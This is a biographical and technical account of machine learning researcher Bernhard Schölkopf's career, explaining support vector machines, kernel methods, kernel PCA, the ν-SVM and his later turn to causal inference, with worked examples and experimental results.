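# Bernhard Schölkopf: his career and work, from Bell Labs to the Max Planck Society

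## Studies and the doctorate on support vector learning, 1988–1997

Bernhard Schölkopf (born 1968 in Stuttgart) is a German researcher in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn rules from examples, and a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. He helped make the support vector machine, a classifier from the early 1990s, a standard tool, and later studied how machines can learn causes as well as correlations. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, honoured him in 2014 for work that "defined the field of 'kernel machines'", as the German science news service idw reported in *Bernhard Schölkopf receives award for outstanding achievement in computer science*.

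### From physics to Bell Labs

Schölkopf studied physics, mathematics and philosophy in Tübingen and London from 1988 to 1994. In Times Higher Education's *Interview with Bernhard Schölkopf* (2019), he recalled also taking courses in archaeology, anthropology and literature, while treating the "hard-core mathematics stuff" seriously. He went to London as an Erasmus exchange student and was surprised by how informal the professors were. One of the first he met sat with his feet on the table and talked to him as a fellow scientist.

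He completed an MSc in mathematics in London in 1992. According to *Bernhard Schölkopf*, his entry in an older report by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he wrote his thesis on algebraic quantum theory and won the university's Lionel Cooper Memorial Prize for it. In 1994 he received a Diplom in physics in Tübingen, then the usual first degree in Germany and roughly equal to a master's.

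Quantum mechanics is also part of his explanation for leaving physics. He told Times Higher Education that a beginner expects to learn what keeps the world together, but is then thrown back into "the role of the observer". How an observer finds structure in the world at all becomes a research question again, and machine learning is one way of working on it. He gave this account a quarter of a century later, but the subject of his London thesis makes it easy to believe.

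He then went on a scholarship to Bell Labs, the research laboratories of the telephone company AT&T in New Jersey, where he joined the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik. The Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, a German foundation for gifted students, supported him from 1992 to 1997, and he acknowledged its support in his papers from Bell Labs. He was at Bell Labs by March 1995, when he spent three weeks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to start a joint study.

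### Why a good fit is not enough

Schölkopf has used the example, quoted in Körber-Stiftung's *Bernhard Schölkopf (2019)*, of telling lay audiences how a program could learn to identify a person as a man or a woman from height and weight. The program receives the height, weight and correct label for each person on a list, and has to produce a rule for people not on the list. In general, there are ℓ examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_ℓ, y_ℓ) from an unknown probability distribution, where each x is a list of numbers and each y is +1 or −1. The task is to find a function within a given set that will rarely mislabel new cases from the same distribution. Generalization is how well a model fitted to examples does on new cases.

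Nobody can compute the error rate on new cases directly, because nobody knows the distribution. The error rate on the training examples is the obvious substitute, but it can be badly misleading. A program could store everyone on the list and answer "man" for anybody else. It would make no errors on the training examples, but its answers about new people would be worthless. The problem arises when the program has too rich a set of rules to choose from. If the set contains a rule for every possible labelling of the examples, one of the rules will fit perfectly whatever the labels are, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the rule will work on new cases.

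Vapnik's answer was to limit the capacity of the set of functions. The theory behind it, statistical learning theory, began in Russia in the 1960s and became widely popular only in the 1990s, after the support vector machine, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, recount. It measures capacity by the VC dimension h (for Vapnik and his colleague Alexey Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of points that functions from the set can split into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have h = 3: they can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen. With probability at least 1 − η, every function in the set then satisfies

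error on new cases ≤ training error + √{ [h(ln(2ℓ/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)] / ℓ }.

The second term grows with capacity and shrinks with the number of examples. Vapnik's principle of structural risk minimization is to arrange the functions in nested sets of increasing capacity, then choose the set and function that minimize the sum of the two terms.

The bound is a poor forecast of the actual error. With 7,300 examples, h = 100 and η = 0.05, the second term is about 0.29, so a perfect fit would guarantee only that the error stays below 29%, while real classifiers trained on that many handwritten digits had error rates of 4 to 7%. The theory is more useful for ranking classifiers. In *Extracting support data for a given task*, Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1995) reported using it to predict which of several digit classifiers would generalize best, based only on the classifiers' training results and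 properties.

### The support vector machine, step by step

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Its boundary is a line for points with two coordinates, a plane for three, and in general a hyperplane, the set of points x with w·x + b = 0. Here w is a vector perpendicular to the boundary, b is a number that shifts it, and w·x is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The classifier is f(x) = sgn(w·x + b), which is +1 on one side of the boundary and −1 on the other.

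If one hyperplane separates the two classes, infinitely many do. To choose among them, one first fixes the scale of w and b so that the training points nearest to the boundary have |w·x + b| = 1. These points are then 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, and the margin, the empty gap between the classes, is 2/‖w‖ wide. A wide margin therefore means a short w, and it also means low capacity. Vapnik had shown that hyperplanes with ‖w‖ ≤ A, on points inside a ball of radius R, have a VC dimension of at most R²A². Without a limit on ‖w‖, the VC dimension is N + 1 in a space of N dimensions, but the limit can keep capacity small however many dimensions there are.

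Real classes overlap, so the method has to tolerate some violations. The optimization problem is to

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The slack variable ξᵢ measures how far example i falls short of its side of the margin, and the constant C sets how heavily these shortfalls are penalized. The sum of the ξᵢ is at least the number of training errors, so the two parts of the expression correspond to the two terms of Vapnik's bound, capacity and training error.

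To solve the problem, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each example's margin constraint and set the derivatives with respect to w and b to zero. The results are w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Putting them back leaves a problem in the multipliers alone:

maximize Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

This is a quadratic program, and standard methods find its global optimum. Most of the αᵢ come out as zero. The training points with nonzero αᵢ are the support vectors, which lie on the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary. Training again on the support vectors alone would give the same boundary.

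Suppose three points lie on a line, with 1 in the negative class and 3 and 5 in the positive class. The boundary with the widest margin is at 2, with w = 1 and b = −2. The points 1 and 3 are the support vectors, each with α = ½. The point 5 has α = 0, and moving it to 50 would not change the solution. In *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, Burges and Schölkopf give a mechanical analogy in which each support vector presses on a stiff sheet along the boundary with force αᵢ, from the side of its own class, and the forces and torques cancel.

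### Kernels

Many problems have no good flat boundary. The remedy is to map each x to a longer list of features φ(x) and to look for the hyperplane there. In the problem above the examples occur only in dot products, and so they do in the finished classifier. It is therefore enough to have a kernel, a similarity function k(x, z) that equals the dot product φ(x)·φ(z) in some feature space. Nobody then has to compute the features, and the decision function becomes

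f(x) = sgn(Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b).

If k(x, z) = (x·z)², x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), then the dot product x·z is 1·3 + 2·1 = 5, so k(x, z) = 25. The matching features are (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²), which are (1, 2√2, 4) for x and (9, 3√2, 1) for z. Their dot product is also 9 + 12 + 4 = 25.

With two coordinates, this saves little computation. But an image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 coordinates. The same kernel with the fifth power then corresponds to about 9.5 billion features, yet computing it takes one dot product of 256 terms and one power. Other kernels give other kinds of classifier. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/c), which decreases as two points get farther apart, gives a radial basis function network, a weighted sum of bumps centred on chosen points. A kernel built on the hyperbolic tangent gives a type of neural network.

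Statisticians were at first suspicious of such huge feature spaces, according to *Kernel methods in machine learning*, a later review that Schölkopf co-wrote. By the usual reasoning, a classifier with billions of features and a few thousand examples should fail on new cases. The limit R²A² gave a theoretical reason to doubt this, and early empirical evidence came from *Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-dimension Classifiers*, in which Guyon, Boser and Vapnik trained high-order polynomial classifiers on little data and found that they generalized better than classifiers with a smaller VC dimension.

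### What Schölkopf found at Bell Labs

Schölkopf invented almost none of this machinery. Isabelle Guyon, who shared an office with Vapnik, recalls in *Data Mining History* (Guyon, 2016) that it came together in 1991. By her account, Vapnik was promoting a widest-margin algorithm he had invented in the 1960s, and her husband, Bernhard Boser, decided to implement it in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. The linear version worked. Vapnik proposed adding products of features, and Guyon instead proposed the kernel trick, which she knew from an older method by Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer. Vapnik resisted because those three had belonged to a competing team at his institute in Russia, but Boser tried it anyway.

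Boser, Guyon and Vapnik published the result in 1992. In 1995, Corinna Cortes and Vapnik added slack variables, which allowed the method to handle overlapping classes. According to *The numerical devices of artificial intelligence* (2019), a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems press release on a later prize, Vapnik was "just beginning" to study SVMs when Schölkopf arrived. Guyon's dates suggest that Vapnik had started somewhat earlier. The release also credits Schölkopf with a decisive part in making SVMs usable in practice, a claim better supported by the papers of those years. Cyber Valley's *Bernhard Schölkopf receives Frontiers of Knowledge Award*, on an honour he later shared with Vapnik and Guyon, likewise credits them with inventing SVMs and him with extending them through kernel methods.

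### The digit experiments

Handwritten digits were the main benchmark in the Bell Labs department where SVMs originated, and Schölkopf's doctoral work kept to them. His 1995 paper with Christopher Burges and Vapnik contains what is probably the most interesting observation of that work. They trained SVMs with polynomial, Gaussian and neural-network kernels on the same digits. Each type built its boundary from only about 4% of the database, and the three subsets overlapped strongly. This was surprising because the kernels correspond to quite different feature spaces. It suggests that which examples matter depends much more on the task than on the type of SVM. Schölkopf and his colleagues thought one might compress a database by discarding the other examples, though their evidence came only from digits.

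In the study that began with the visit to MIT, Schölkopf, Sung and colleagues tested whether support vectors make better centres for a radial basis function network than the usual ones. *Comparing Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernels to Radial Basis Function Classifiers* (1996) describes the three systems they built to recognize handwritten digits. They used US Postal Service images of digits from envelopes in Buffalo, about 7,300 for training and 2,007 for testing, each 16 by 16 pixels. The classical system grouped the images of each digit into clusters, placed a centre in the middle of each cluster, and set the weights by backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks. The second was an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, whose training supplies both centres and weights. The third took its centres from the SVM and its weights from backpropagation, to separate the effects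 of the two choices. Each system had ten recognizers, one per digit, and chose the digit whose recognizer responded most strongly.

*An Evaluation of Support Vector Machines as a Pattern Recognition Tool* (2014) lists the ten-class error rates. The last column shows the total number of mistakes made by the ten separate recognizers. The original study gives these mistakes for each digit.

| System | Centres | Weights | Ten-class test error | Mistakes of the ten recognizers |
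|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical network | cluster means | backpropagation | 6.7% | 290 |
| Hybrid | support vectors | backpropagation | 4.9% | 205 |
| Full SVM | support vectors | SVM training | 4.2% | 187 |

Most of the improvement from the classical network to the SVM, 1.8 of the 2.5 percentage points, came with the change of centres. The older view had treated centres as templates, or typical examples of a digit, whereas support vectors are closer to the opposite, the difficult cases near the boundary. The gap between the hybrid and the full SVM amounts to about 14 test images, too few to support a firm conclusion. The researchers also gave the classical network as many centres per digit as the SVM had found support vectors for that digit. This kept the sizes comparable, but they did not look for the size that suited the classical network best.

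An SVM of this kind knows nothing about images. Shift a "7" by one pixel and it is still a 7 to any reader, but to the classifier it is a different list of numbers. One could add shifted copies of every training image, at the price of a much larger training set and much slower training. Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1996), in *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines*, proposed a cheaper way, which rests on the fact that the support vectors alone determine the boundary:

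1. Train an SVM and keep its support vectors.
2. Apply the known invariance to those vectors only, for example by shifting each image one pixel in each of four directions. The copies are the "virtual support vectors".
3. Train a second SVM on the result.

Burges and Schölkopf tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of digits, with a polynomial kernel of degree five. The recognizer for the digit 0 had 1,206 support vectors, so its successor trained on 4,824 shifted images. Shifting the whole training set would have produced 240,000. The combined test error of the ten recognizers fell from 1.4% to 1.0%. Nine of them improved, and the one for the digit 4 still made 30 mistakes.

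The second machine was slower than the first because it had about twice as many support vectors, and classifying an image means computing a kernel with each of them. Burges's "reduced set" method addressed this by approximating the boundary with far fewer artificial vectors. With this method, the second machine ran 22 times faster than the original SVM and had an error rate of 1.1%.

Neural networks still did better on MNIST. The best one tested, a combination of several convolutional networks from Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs, had an error rate of 0.7%. Burges and Schölkopf conceded that SVMs were "not in this league yet", but mentioned a newer version of theirs with 0.8%. SVMs took the lead only after Schölkopf's doctorate, when DeCoste and Schölkopf (2002) reported the lowest test error on MNIST up to then in *Training invariant support vector machines*. In the meantime, Schölkopf,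 Simard and colleagues had also tried to build prior knowledge into the kernel itself. In *Prior Knowledge in Support Vector Kernels*, they constructed kernels for known invariances and for the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together.

### The thesis and its prize

Schölkopf received his doctorate in computer science, summa cum laude, from the Technical University (TU) of Berlin in 1997 for his 173-page thesis, *Support vector learning*. Besides the work on SVMs, the thesis introduces kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of a classical method for summarizing data. Vapnik writes in the foreword (Schölkopf, 1997) that the SVM "became so popular" in many ways thanks to Schölkopf's work.

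This is a supervisor's praise for his student, but it has some independent support, at least for the work on digits. In a tutorial on SVMs from about the same time, Burges (himself a co-author) cites four papers on handwritten digit recognition, three of which list Schölkopf as an author. Other researchers also helped spread the method, and Burges credits them with early applications to face detection, speaker identification and text classification.

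Sources differ on who supervised the thesis. Schölkopf names Vapnik as "main advisor" on his institute page, *Bernhard Schölkopf*, while other biographical accounts list both Vapnik and Stefan Jähnichen, a computer scientist at TU Berlin. The two versions are compatible, because Vapnik worked in New Jersey and the degree came from Berlin, so a professor there may well have been the formal supervisor.

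The German Informatics Society chose the thesis as the best German doctorate in computer science of its year. Schölkopf summarized it in German in *Support-Vektor-Lernen* (Schölkopf, 1998), a chapter in the volume of outstanding computer science dissertations of 1997. On 17 September 1998, TU Berlin announced that a doctoral student had received an award for a computer science dissertation (press release no. 209, *Medieninformationen im September 1998*).

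## Kernel methods and the first Max Planck directorship, 1997–2010

After his doctorate, Schölkopf worked at the German National Research Center for Computer Science (GMD) in Berlin from 1997 to 1999, Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, from 1999 to 2000, and Biowulf Technologies, a biotech start-up in New York, from 2000 to 2001 (Schölkopf, 2025, *Curriculum Vitae*). In 2001 he became a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. During these years the SVM became part of a larger family of algorithms, called kernel methods, that use the data only through a kernel.

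### Kernel PCA

The work behind this family of methods began shortly before the first of these posts. A kernel can replace the dot products in any algorithm that can be written using only dot products, not just in the SVM. In *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem*, submitted in December 1996, Schölkopf, Smola and Müller (1998) observed that people knew this in principle but had hardly used it outside SVMs. Alexander Smola and Klaus-Robert Müller were at GMD, which Schölkopf had visited twice. His address on the paper was the Tübingen institute where he later became a director.

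They chose principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarize data with many coordinates. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The positions of the data along these directions are the principal components, and a few of them often capture most of the structure. But the directions are straight, so PCA can miss curved structure. Kernel PCA applies PCA in the feature space of a kernel, where a straight direction can correspond to a curve in the original data.

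The feature space may have billions of dimensions, but nobody has to search all of it. Every direction V in which the mapped examples vary is a weighted sum of those examples, V = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ). With M examples, there are only M weights to find:

1. Compute the M × M kernel matrix K, with entries Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ).
2. Centre the data in feature space by replacing K with K − EK − KE + EKE, where E is the M × M matrix whose entries all equal 1/M. This subtracts the mean of the mapped examples, which one could not compute directly.
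3. Find the eigenvectors α and eigenvalues μ of the centred matrix, which satisfy Kα = μα. The largest eigenvalue belongs to the direction with the most variation.
4. Scale each α so that μ(α·α) = 1, which gives V length 1.
5. For a new point x, compute the component Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, x), with the kernel values centred in the same way.

Kernel PCA can be illustrated with the points −1, 0 and 1 on a line and the kernel k(x, z) = (xz)², whose only feature is x². The centred kernel matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, 2/3, with α = (½, −1, ½), and the component of a point x is x² − 2/3. This gives −1 and 1 the value 1/3, and 0 the value −2/3. Kernel PCA therefore groups the two outer points and separates them from the middle one, which no linear projection of the original points could do.

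Schölkopf and colleagues tested the method on the postal digits from his doctoral work. They computed the components from 3,000 training images, then trained a linear SVM on them. These are some of the error rates on the 2,007 test images:

| Number of components | Ordinary PCA | Kernel PCA, degree 4 | Kernel PCA, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.6% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 256 | 8.7% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
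| 2,048 | not possible | 4.1% | 4.0% |

Ordinary PCA gives at most 256 components because the images have 256 pixels. Kernel PCA's best error rate, 4.0%, equalled that of a nonlinear SVM and was better than the 5.0% of an early convolutional network. The 4.0% is slightly optimistic because it is the lowest of 46 scores on the same test images. Still, matching the SVM was a good result because kernel PCA had extracted its features without using labels.

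The three researchers listed the method's drawbacks. A direction in feature space may not correspond to any possible image, which makes it hard to interpret. The matrix K becomes unwieldy when there are very many examples. The researchers also had no general way to choose the best kernel for a task. The last two problems later became arguments against kernel methods as a whole.

### Berlin and a parameter with a meaning

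At GMD, Schölkopf and Smola worked on the theory common to kernel methods. *On a Kernel-Based Method for Pattern Recognition, Regression, Approximation, and Operator Inversion* (Smola and Schölkopf, 1998) treated SVMs as a special case of one framework, alongside older techniques such as ridge regression, which fits data by least squares with a penalty on large weights. GMD gave Schölkopf its 1998 prize for the best scientific project, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He also co-chaired the first two workshops on kernels, held in Breckenridge, Colorado, in 1998 and 1999.

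A more practical result of the Berlin years concerned the constant C, which sets how heavily an SVM penalizes violations of the margin. It has no natural scale. A user who sets C = 10 has little idea what that will do, and usually has to try many values. Schölkopf, Smola and colleagues (2000), in *New Support Vector Algorithms*, replaced C with a parameter ν (the Greek letter nu) between 0 and 1. The ν-SVM solves the problem

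minimize ½‖w‖² − νρ + (1/ℓ) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ρ ≥ 0.

The new variable ρ replaces the fixed 1 in the original constraints, so the margin is now 2ρ/‖w‖ wide. If the solution has ρ above zero, the fraction of training points that are misclassified or lie inside the margin, called margin errors, is at most ν, and the fraction that are support vectors is at least ν.

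Both bounds follow from the multipliers αᵢ. In the ν-SVM each αᵢ is at most 1/ℓ, and together they add up to ν. With ν = 0.1 and 1,000 training points, no multiplier exceeds 0.001 and their sum is 0.1. Every margin error has a multiplier of 0.001, so there can be at most 100 of them. No support vector has a larger multiplier than that, so it takes at least 100 support vectors to reach the sum.

The two fractions can be far apart on small samples. Schölkopf and colleagues tested the corresponding method for regression with ν = 0.2 and found no errors and 40% support vectors with 10 examples, and 10% errors and 28% support vectors with 50. With 2,000 examples both figures were 20%, as their theory predicted for large samples. The ν-SVM gives the user a setting whose effect is known in advance, but it does not find better boundaries than the original SVM, which gives the same boundary for some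 value of C.

### Cambridge and the representer theorem

At Microsoft Research, Schölkopf used the same parameter for data without labels. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) set out to find a simple region such that a new point from the same source would fall outside it with a probability of at most ν. Their method, now known as the one-class SVM, separates the mapped examples from the origin of the feature space with as wide a margin as possible. Points on the origin's side of the boundary count as unusual. The method is useful when there are many normal examples but few or no abnormal ones, as when detecting faults in a machine that seldom breaks down.

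By then there were many kernel algorithms, and each seemed to need its own argument for why a computer could run it. The feature space of a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions, and a computer cannot search through infinitely many numbers. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, gave one argument for a large class of algorithms. Suppose an algorithm looks for the function f that minimizes

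cost(f(x₁), …, f(xₘ)) + g(‖f‖).

The cost compares the values of f at the m training points with the correct answers, in any way one likes. ‖f‖ is the length of f as a vector in the feature space, a measure of how complicated f is, and g is any strictly increasing function. The theorem states that every minimizer has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x),

with one term for each training point. An infinite-dimensional search becomes a search for m numbers.

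The short proof splits f into a weighted sum of the mapped training points and a remainder v perpendicular to all of them. The value of f at a training point is the dot product of f with that mapped point, and v contributes nothing to it. The first term is therefore the same with or without v. A nonzero v makes f longer and so raises the second term, which means v must be zero for any minimizer.

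George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba had proved the theorem for squared errors and a squared penalty in 1971, and others had extended it to other costs. The new version allowed a wider choice of g, including penalties taken directly from bounds on the error rate. Schölkopf and colleagues' conclusion that one could "recklessly carry out algorithms in infinite dimensional spaces" was slightly too optimistic, because the theorem gives the form of the solution but does not make it easy to find. Unless the cost and g are convex (bowl-shaped), an algorithm may get stuck in a local minimum that is not the best solution overall.

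The theorem also assumes almost nothing about the inputs, which can be any objects as long as the kernel is symmetric and positive definite. Positive definite means that Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative for any choice of objects xᵢ and real numbers cᵢ. The inputs can therefore be strings of letters or DNA sequences instead of lists of numbers, which was relevant to Schölkopf's next employer because it was interested in biology.

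### Biowulf Technologies

Biowulf wanted to use SVMs in medicine. In August 2000, Barnhill, Guyon and Weston filed a patent application for the company on using SVMs to identify patterns relevant to diagnosis, prognosis and treatment. Guyon had co-invented the SVM at Bell Labs. Schölkopf is not listed as an inventor, so the application is better evidence of the company's aims than of his own work there.

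One of those aims was to find out which genes distinguish cancerous from healthy tissue. A laboratory can measure the activity of thousands of genes but may have samples from only a few dozen patients. A wide margin keeps the capacity of an SVM small even with so many genes and so few samples. A doctor would also rather test for a handful of genes than for thousands. In a related application, Barnhill and colleagues described a procedure for choosing them. It trains an SVM, removes the genes with the smallest weights, and repeats this with the remaining genes until only a small set is left that still separates the two groups.

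While at Biowulf, Schölkopf wrote an introduction to the field for biologists with Guyon and Weston. *Statistical Learning and Kernel Methods in Bioinformatics* starts with a classifier simpler than the SVM. It computes the mean of each class in feature space and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer mean. Written with kernels, the rule compares the point's average similarity to the examples of one class with its average similarity to those of the other, plus a constant. An SVM instead drops most examples and gives the rest unequal weights.

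Schölkopf lived in New York for a year and was there on 11 September 2001, he said in an interview for New York University (Ball, 2013). His move to Tübingen was gradual. *Incorporating Invariances in Non-Linear Support Vector Machines* (Chapelle and Schölkopf, 2001) lists both Biowulf and the Max Planck institute as affiliations.

### The department in Tübingen

A Max Planck director heads a department with long-term funding and a free choice of research. Directors have no regular teaching load and can hire doctoral students and postdocs from the department's own budget, while professors at German universities usually have to teach every term and fund much of their research group from grants, each for a set project and a few years. A director can therefore start work that may take a decade to produce results, or change subject, without first convincing a funding agency. Schölkopf, who has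 benefited from the system more than most, told Times Higher Education that it worked "amazingly well" because it was "driven only by science". His career is a fair example, as he began to move into causal inference around 2005, while kernel methods were still doing well.

In 2005 his department was called Statistical Learning Theory and Empirical Inference. The Max Planck Society's *Where machines go to school* (2005) describes its work on finding faces in camera images. A program has to check a huge number of patches in each image for a face. An ordinary SVM is slow at this because it compares every patch with every support vector. Schölkopf and his colleagues first replaced the support vectors with a much smaller set, as Burges had done for digits, which made the search 30 times faster. They then arranged the comparisons in stages. One or two vectors were enough to rule out a piece of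 wall or clothing, and only patches that looked like faces went on to the later stages, which used several dozen vectors. This version was 900 times faster than the original.

The department also worked on a way for completely paralysed people to communicate. Such patients can often still hear, so the idea was to record their brain waves while they concentrated on sounds and have an SVM classify the recordings as "yes" or "no". Schölkopf was managing director of the whole institute from August 2006 to July 2009.

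The kernel two-sample test, which came out of the same department, assesses whether two sets of measurements come from the same distribution, for example before two laboratories pool their data. Arthur Gretton, Karsten Borgwardt, Malte Rasch, Schölkopf and Smola published it in 2007, with a fuller account in 2012. The test measures the squared distance between the two samples' means in feature space. This equals the average kernel value within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. With a Gaussian kernel, two distributions have the same mean in feature space only if they are identical, so the test can detect any kind of difference, given enough data. To judge whether the distance is larger than chance would produce, one can shuffle the measurements between the samples many times and compare it with the distances that result.

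Schölkopf already saw a limit to this line of research in the 2005 article. He said that natural scientists expect a model to give insight, whereas learning theorists judge it by generalization, "a quantity that a priori has nothing to do with insight".

### The digit record and the return of neural networks

Kernel methods reached their high point on images in 2002, when Dennis DeCoste and Schölkopf extended the virtual support vector method from Schölkopf's doctoral years. They beat the Bell Labs networks with an error rate of 0.56% on the MNIST digits, or 56 mistakes in 10,000 test images. The record was important at the time, but in 2012 Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and Jürgen Schmidhuber reached 0.23% with a group of convolutional networks.

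By then networks were also winning on harder images. In the same year a convolutional network trained on about 1.2 million photographs won the ImageNet object recognition contest by a wide margin. One reason kernel methods could not keep up is the size of the kernel matrix, which has 9 million entries for the 3,000 digits in the kernel PCA experiment and would have 1.44 trillion for 1.2 million photographs. There are ways to approximate the matrix, but the computation needed to train a network grows much more slowly with the number of examples and is well suited to graphics processors.

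The choice of features was probably even more important. With a standard kernel, the researcher fixes the features before training, and the algorithm only weights the examples. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels gives two photographs of the same dog a low similarity if the dog has moved. A deep network learns its features from the data, layer by layer, and can learn to use ears and fur to recognize dogs. The problem is harder with language, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and nobody knows how to write down a kernel that captures this in general. Networks can learn it from very large amounts of text.

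Schölkopf understood the importance of scale. In 2013 he told Ball that on some problems in biology, a system trained on a few hundred examples did no better than guessing, while one trained on a few million was close to perfect. He also pointed out that companies such as Google owned the largest collections of labelled images. He was also open to neural networks. From 2008 he sat on the advisory committee of a Canadian research programme founded by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and he chaired it from 2014 to 2019. In his CV, he calls the programme "instrumental" in establishing deep learning.

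Kernels remain useful where data are scarce or where a researcher needs a statistical test more than a prediction. Gaussian processes, which use a kernel to predict a value and its uncertainty, help researchers choose the next experiment when each one is expensive. Kernel tests of independence are common in causal inference. Gretton has also developed kernel methods for estimating treatment effects. He lectured on causal effect estimation at a summer school in Tübingen in 2026, according to the programme published by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

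### A journal, a school and former students

Schölkopf also influenced the field by helping to launch the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which started in 2000 as a free online alternative to *Machine Learning*, an established journal with expensive subscriptions. In 2001 he and 39 other members of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board resigned in a public letter and backed the new journal. He was one of its founding action editors, who handle the review of individual papers, and later its co-editor-in-chief for eight years. It became one of the leading journals in the field, and its papers are still free to read.

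He and Smola also founded the Machine Learning Summer Schools, which bring students together with established researchers for a week or two of lectures. According to ELLIS, more than 250 students attended the 50th school, held in Tübingen from 31 August to 11 September 2026. Schölkopf helped organize it, and Smola, now at Boson AI, lectured on running large language models efficiently. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral AI, made a surprise visit and recalled attending an earlier school in Tübingen as a student.

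In his CV of October 2025, Schölkopf counts more than 50 former students and postdocs in tenured or tenure-track positions. Borgwardt is a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biochemistry. Carl Rasmussen is at Cambridge, Stefanie Jegelka at MIT, Koji Tsuda at the University of Tokyo, and Gunnar Rätsch and Jonas Peters at ETH Zürich. Gretton is at University College London and by 2026 was also at Google DeepMind. The CV lists Olivier Bousquet at Google in Zürich, but by the 2026 summer school he was at Mistral AI.

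Two of the people on the list went to OpenAI. Schölkopf lists Joaquin Quiñonero Candela as its "head of preparedness", who assesses severe risks from the company's models. This was out of date, because Candela had announced in July 2025 that he was moving to lead OpenAI's recruiting. The other is Giambattista Parascandolo, a more recent doctoral student, who according to the CV leads OpenAI's reasoning team and was a core contributor to its o1, o3 and GPT-5 thinking models. He was still at OpenAI in 2026, when he gave the first talk at the summer school and asked the students what they would do if, in a few years, a single prompt to an AI model could do their whole PhD. Mensch and Bousquet answered that a doctorate teaches more than how to solve scientific problems, and that someone still has to decide which problems are worth posing.

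## Causal inference and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, 2005–2022

### Why statistical dependence is not enough

The error guarantees behind SVMs hold only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, and in practice they often do not. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) give the example of a vision program that normally recognizes cows with high accuracy but may miss one standing on a beach. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the program can use grass as a clue, but that clue is missing on a beach. Such a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use is called a distribution shift.

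Interventions raise a related problem. Suppose the activity of genes A and B has the same strong correlation with a trait, but A causes the trait while B only shares a common cause with it. Switching off gene A will weaken the trait, but switching off gene B will not affect it. A model that uses only the correlations cannot predict this difference. Causal inference uses data and assumptions to work out what causes what and what an intervention would change.

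Its standard mathematical language comes largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a structural causal model, every variable Xᵢ has an equation

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for its direct causes and Uᵢ for noise that is independent of the noise in the other equations. To find the effect of an intervention, one replaces the equation of the chosen variable with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. In the example, the equation for the trait contains gene A but not gene B, so fixing B at zero does not change the trait.

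In 2005 Schölkopf and Gretton published kernel tests of independence, which later became tools for causal inference. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf dates his interest in the reverse, using causality to improve machine learning, to "2009 or 2010". One stimulus was an old story, probably a legend, about a neural network that seemed to have learned to classify tanks but was relying on the weather or the time of day in the photographs. Schölkopf had already built classifiers that ignored known changes, such as shifts in a digit's position. He hoped that a causal model could make a classifier robust to changes like the weather in the tank photographs.

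### Telling cause from effect

With three or more variables, the pattern of independences among them can reveal part of the causal structure. With two it reveals nothing. Temperature and altitude are correlated across weather stations, and the correlation alone fits "altitude affects temperature" as well as the reverse. In 2009 Patrik Hoyer, Schölkopf and three colleagues published a way to break the tie. They assumed that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise:

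Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X.

Apart from special cases, data from such a model cannot also fit a model of the same form from Y to X. Suppose X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and Y is X plus 0 or 1, decided by a coin toss. Whatever X is, Y is equally likely to be X or X + 1, so the noise does not depend on X. In the other direction, if Y is 0, X must be 0, but if Y is 1, X could be 0 or 1. The uncertainty about X therefore depends on Y, so X cannot be a function of Y plus independent noise.

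With real measurements, the method works as follows:

1. Fit a curve that predicts Y from X, and compute the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values.
2. Measure how strongly the residuals depend on X, for instance with a kernel test.
3. Do the same with X and Y swapped.
4. Choose the direction in which the residuals are closer to independent.

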